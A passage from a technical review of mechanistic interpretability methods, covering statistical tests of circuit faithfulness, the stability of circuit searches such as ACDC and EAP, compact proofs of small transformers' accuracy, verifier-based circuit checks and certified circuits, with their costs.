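| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the model on 40% to 60% of prompts | The circuit and the model perform differently |
| Independence | After ablating the circuit, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the original scores | Something relevant to the task remains outside the circuit |
| Minimality | Removing an edge matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant ones | The circuit contains an unnecessary edge |
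| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | The circuit is better than chance would explain |

The minimality test creates irrelevant edges by adding a random path to the circuit, then measures the effect of removing one of them. The sufficiency test compares the circuit with 100 random circuits built from complete paths between input and output, which are a harder comparison than circuits built from unconnected edges. To reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

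Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. The two circuits in models compiled from a known program passed the equivalence, independence and minimality tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Removing about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and half from the greater-than circuit made little difference to their faithfulness. Yet both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, probably because even these random circuits usually lacked something important.

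Passing the equivalence, independence or minimality test means only that there was too little evidence to reject the null hypothesis, so these tests are easier to pass with fewer prompts. For example, a circuit that scores below the model on 80% of prompts passes the equivalence test with ten prompts but fails it with 100. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass.

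### An unreliable method or several circuits

If repeated searches give different circuits, the method may be unreliable or the model may contain several sufficient circuits. The Llama circuits that rarely matched the model's answers suggest that the method is unreliable, as does the improvement from CEAP. The Pythia circuits suggest that the model contains several sufficient sets of edges, because most of them still worked on words from other bands. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports exhaustive tests of small groups of neurons in language models. Other subsets of a group were often sufficient when the model's confidence in its answer was low, but less often when it was high.

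*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that different circuits behave alike. It compares circuits found with different objectives, ablations, prompts and other reasonable choices. The circuits varied less than random circuits of the same size (0.27 against 0.42 on the paper's instability measure), but their behaviour agreed hardly more than by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). This doesn't contradict the Pythia results, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the ablation and other settings the same.

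The model may also process different prompts in different ways. Sun found separate families of circuits in Gemma 2 2B for adding numbers of different lengths. Accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on whether the longer number came first. A method that produced more stable circuits would have hidden this difference.

Stability can also come from describing the model too coarsely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, for six tasks and five models, circuits of heads and MLP blocks were much more consistent within a task than circuits of neurons. But the coarser circuits also shared most of their components across unrelated tasks, so some of their consistency may come from parts that almost every task uses.

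The following measurements would help to tell an unreliable method from several sufficient circuits:

1. Run the search on several separate samples of the same kind of prompt, then repeat it with larger samples. If the overlap rises substantially, sampling error caused much of the instability.
2. Keep the largest sample and change only arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point or the order in which ACDC tests edges. In Chen and colleagues' ACDC runs with different orders, IOI circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 appeared in all of them.
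3. Test all the circuits on the same new prompts, with the same ablation, and compare their full output distributions with the model's. If they differ in structure but are all faithful, the model has several sufficient circuits. If most are unfaithful, the search is unreliable.

The second step matters because EAP has no random start or search order. With enough prompts it would converge on one circuit, even in a model with many others that work equally well. A stable result from EAP is therefore not evidence that the circuit is unique.

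The extra computation depends on the search method. At the speeds Bhaskar and colleagues measured for IOI in GPT-2 small, five searches with 200 examples and five with 800 would take about nine minutes with EAP, eight hours with Edge Pruning and nearly six days with ACDC. Testing the ten resulting circuits on 200 new prompts adds only 2,000 ablated runs. The Pythia study took about 736 GPU-hours, or almost ten per circuit. EAP-IG would have been much faster, but in the larger models its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

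Bootstrapping saved scores, as in the edge selection from the 2025 shared task, adds very little computation. For GPT-2 small, the scores for 1,000 prompts would take about 130 megabytes at 32 bits per score. Researchers can then report how often each edge appears across the resampled circuits, rather than reporting a single circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this across different search settings to separate a stable core from edges that depend on the settings, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) adds a guarantee of stability under limited changes to the dataset. Combining repeated searches can also improve the circuit. In the Pythia study, keeping only the edges found in at least two of the three samples raised accuracy by about five percentage points, but required three ACDC searches instead of one.

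## Guarantees by proof and their cost

A circuit may fail on an untested prompt, however many prompts researchers have tested. A proof can rule out such failures for every input, or every replacement value, in a range the researchers define. Proofs usually require more computation, a weaker claim, or both.

### Proving how often a small transformer is right

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, no MLP block and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. Running a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, proves its exact accuracy. But each extra number multiplies the cases by 64, so four numbers was the most the team could feasibly check this way.

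To find shorter proofs, they first worked out how the models solve the task. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in value, so for the input 12, 60, 35, 20 nearly all of it goes to 60. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the head hardly matter.

A compact proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any model with this architecture, the number can't exceed the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the program gives that part the value that would reduce accuracy the most, instead of an average or a value from another prompt. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

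One shortcut checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This is enough because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. For example, the model must be right on (12, 60, 35, 20) if it is right on every simpler input made from those numbers with the same largest and last numbers, such as (60, 12, 12, 20) and (35, 60, 35, 20). The program can also reuse many intermediate results. Together, these savings reduce the work by a factor of about four million.

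Shorter proofs don't check every combination of three numbers. They treat all sufficiently small numbers as one case, because the head barely attends to them. The table gives the average guarantee for some of the 102 proof strategies.

| What the program goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
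| The same, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last three proofs take about the same number of operations here, and the simplifications would save a noticeable amount only in larger models.

Much of the loss comes from bounding parts of a calculation separately. Suppose two parts both depend on a number y. When y is 1, the first part contributes 5 and the second contributes 0. When y is 2, these values are swapped. Their sum is always 5, but a program that minimises each part separately gets a total of 0, because it uses a different y for each. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before minimising. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table would be 34.9%.

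### Why small errors add up

The attention scores follow one dominant pattern, which depends on the size of the number attended to. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern, so leaving out the others changes the scores very little. But the scores come from a product of four weight matrices, and a shorter proof has to avoid multiplying them out. Simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the leftover errors combined in the worst way gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial.

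Suppose a result includes 100 errors of 0.1, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They usually add up to about 1, but without knowing their signs, a proof must allow for a total of 10. If 100 such results are then added together, the worst-case error is 100 times the typical error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice, so the problem may be worse in deep networks.

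More accurate explanations led to better guarantees. In models where the dominant pattern was stronger, proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds, although this explained only 41% of the variation for the type of proof with the clearest trend. A low bound is hard to interpret, because a guarantee of 28% accuracy for models that are almost always right could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that its errors are hard to bound. The theorem concerns only the model's accuracy, and the evidence for the mechanism is that it allows a short proof with a tight bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this approach as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation, however researchers found it.

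Later research extended the approach to MLP blocks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for an MLP that helps to add numbers modulo a fixed number, as on a clock face. Earlier analyses had described the algorithm without explaining how the MLP did its part. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how a proof could in principle be built from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose features span several layers. To bound the error at each layer, the proof multiplies the previous layer's error by the most that the layer can magnify any difference. If every layer could double an error, ten layers could turn 0.01 into about 10. Features that share a neuron add further error, because the proof assigns each neuron only to its dominant feature.

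### Checking circuits with a verifier

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a more direct claim about fidelity, that a circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's. With f for the network's output, f_C for the circuit's and α for the values of all components outside the circuit, they define two kinds of robustness:

- A circuit is input-robust if |f_C(z, α) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a region, with α fixed. In the experiments, α is zero and the region contains every image whose pixels all differ by at most ε from those of a given image.
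- A circuit is patching-robust if |f_C(x, α) − f(x)| ≤ δ for a given image x and every α that the network could produce on some image in the region.

Hadad and colleagues check these properties with a neural-network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given range makes a network produce an unwanted result. It computes limits on the network's output and splits the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose. Since a verifier takes a single network, they join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and the unwanted result is a difference greater than δ between their outputs. For patching robustness, the joined network has two inputs, x and z. The circuit runs on x, while the full model runs on z and supplies the values for everything outside the circuit.

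The search works much like ACDC, but it removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still satisfies the property. The sampling-based version instead checks the difference on three images. The table compares the two versions on input robustness for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). Sizes are the average number of components kept.

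| Data | Components | Sampling: time | Sampling: size | Sampling: robust | Verifier: time | Verifier: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

All the verifier's circuits were robust, as the method guarantees. Most of the circuits from sampling failed, even though no pixel could change by more than 0.015. However, the sampling-based search used only the three original images. Including altered images in the search, especially ones chosen to cause large differences, would show how much of the gap in robustness can be closed without a proof. The verifier took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling.

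The guarantee depends heavily on ε and δ. For MNIST, ε is 0.01 and δ is 2, and only the logit of the correct digit has to stay within the tolerance δ. A change of 2 in that logit could be enough to make the model predict another digit. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε to 0.05, the verified circuits grew to include almost the entire network, an average of 28.8 of its 34 neurons.

For patching robustness, they compared the verified search with searches that replaced activations with zeros or averages. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits from the latter were robust, depending on the data and the replacement. These percentages exclude circuits for which the verifier timed out, as it did in 31% of cases for CIFAR-10. The verified search took about three minutes for TaxiNet and 90 minutes for CIFAR-10.

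Patching robustness is a weaker test of a circuit than its name suggests, because the replacement values come from images almost identical to the original and still carry nearly all of its information. A circuit can therefore pass while leaving out components that the model needs. This probably explains why the verified MNIST circuits shrank to 11.3 neurons when ε was 0.005, while circuits found by replacing values with zeros or averages kept about 19. In a later experiment that required both kinds of robustness, one search removed every component and still satisfied the test, a case that Hadad and colleagues left out of their results.

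### Proving that a circuit is small

A circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues call it locally minimal if removing any single component breaks the required property, and subset-minimal if removing any group of components does. It is cardinally minimal if no circuit with fewer components has the property. A weaker form, quasi-minimality, requires only that the circuit have at least one component whose removal breaks the property.

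For example, suppose a network adds three components, ReLU(x), −ReLU(x) and x, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For positive x, the output is x, and removing any one component changes it, so the full network is locally minimal. But removing the first two together leaves the output unchanged, so the network isn't subset-minimal. A search that tests one component at a time would keep all three.

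Such a search is certain to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds for a combination of input and patching robustness, provided that activations from different inputs can always occur together on a single input. This is a strong condition because, in an ordinary network, each layer's activations determine those of the next. Combining one layer's activations from one image with a later layer's activations from another therefore usually gives a state that no image produces.

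Under the same assumption, they can also calculate a lower limit on circuit size by finding blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full network breaks the property. Every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. If {A} and {B, C} are blocking sets, for example, a valid circuit needs A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two components. In the MNIST network, some circuits from the ordinary search matched this limit.

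Testing every group of up to three of the 34 neurons takes 6,579 verifier queries for one image. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, before counting any groups of three.

### Certifying that the search gives a stable answer

*Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee about the search, namely that its choice of components does not depend on a few particular examples. The procedure works with any circuit search:

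1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the search on the rest.
2. Repeat this, usually 1,000 times, and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
3. Include a component if the counts show with high confidence that it appears in more than a share τ of such runs, and exclude it if they show that it is absent from more than that share.
4. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

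With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, changing one example can affect only the 40% of runs that keep it. A component that appeared in 96% of runs would still appear in at least 56%, so the majority vote can't change. Changes to r examples affect at most 1 − pʳ of the runs, so the vote is safe for up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. Here r is 1.

This calculation guarantees that the majority vote on a component stays the same, but not that the vote stays above the 95% threshold. A component that fell from 96% to 56% would keep its majority, but the method would abstain and drop it from the circuit. The paper's theorem states that the decision to include or exclude a component stays the same, but its proof covers only the majority vote, so the certified circuit could still change within the stated limit.

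A higher p protects the vote against more changes but leaves less data for each run. In GPT-2 small, p = 0.99 and τ = 0.95 protect it against 59 changes. Each dataset had 100 prompts, so a run used one prompt on average, and about 37% of random deletions would leave none. In the image experiments, circuits certified for 59 changes lost accuracy with 50 images per class but not with 1,000.

### What the repeated searches cost

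A thousand searches would normally take a thousand times as long as one. *Certified Circuits* avoids this by saving the scores for each example and reusing them, so each repetition only requires computing a new average. Bootstrapping can reuse scores in the same way. The table gives the time to find one circuit in ResNet-101, an image classifier.

| Repetitions | Without saved scores | With saved scores | Compared with one search |
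|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 s | – | 1.0 |
| 100 | 101 s | 1.01 s | 1.0 |
| 500 | 504 s | 1.62 s | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,007 s | 2.42 s | 2.4 |

The time this takes grows with the number of repetitions, n, although the paper summarises it as about 2.4 times as long as one search and "independent of n in practice". In the paper's table, each repetition beyond 100 adds about 1.6 milliseconds, so 10,000 would take around 16 seconds. That is still very little, and the practical conclusion holds for searches such as EAP-IG that average scores over prompts. It doesn't hold for Edge Pruning, which has to train its masks again for every sample. At the speed Bhaskar and colleagues measured on 200 examples, a thousand runs would take about a month.

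### Stable circuits that differ from the model

The certified circuits were often smaller than those from a single search. On the greater-than task, the most accurate EAP-IG circuit kept 4% of GPT-2 small's edges and the certified circuit kept 1%, and both were always right on new prompts of the same kind. On IOI, the share fell from 30% to 12.9%, which is still about 4,200 edges. The team chose the best of nine combinations of p and τ for each task, so part of the reduction may come from this selection.

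None of this guarantees fidelity, since a search that ignored its data and always returned the same hundred edges would be perfectly stable. In the image experiments, the certified circuits were often right where the full model was wrong. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the full ResNet-101 was right 78% of the time and the circuits 95%, so they must have disagreed with the model on at least 17% of images. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the model was right 7% of the time and the circuits 94%. Each circuit was tested on images of its own class, and removing the channels that favour other classes makes the right answer easier to reach.

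### From small networks to language models

*Certified Circuits* can run on GPT-2 small because it does not need to analyse the network's internal computation. Proofs that do are limited to far smaller models. GPT-2 small has about 14,000 times as many weights as the transformers of Gross and colleagues. It has about 430 times as many as the largest network that Hadad and colleagues verified, a traffic-sign model with about 273,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes. Their MNIST search took an average of 18 seconds per neuron. At 18 seconds per edge, GPT-2 small would take about a week, but each query would be much harder. Verification is also NP-hard, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

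Proofs about text also need a different kind of input range from proofs about images. Slightly changing every pixel gives another possible image, but slightly changing a word's embedding usually gives a point that corresponds to no word. A proof over such points could hold without covering any additional sentences.

For a narrow task, the simplest proof may be to test every possible sentence. With one sentence template, 100 names, 20 places and 20 objects, there are 3.96 million Mary-and-John sentences. Comparing a circuit with GPT-2 small takes two runs per sentence, so at a hundred runs a second, testing them all would take about 22 hours. The result would be exact for that template and the chosen ablation, but each additional template would take as long again.
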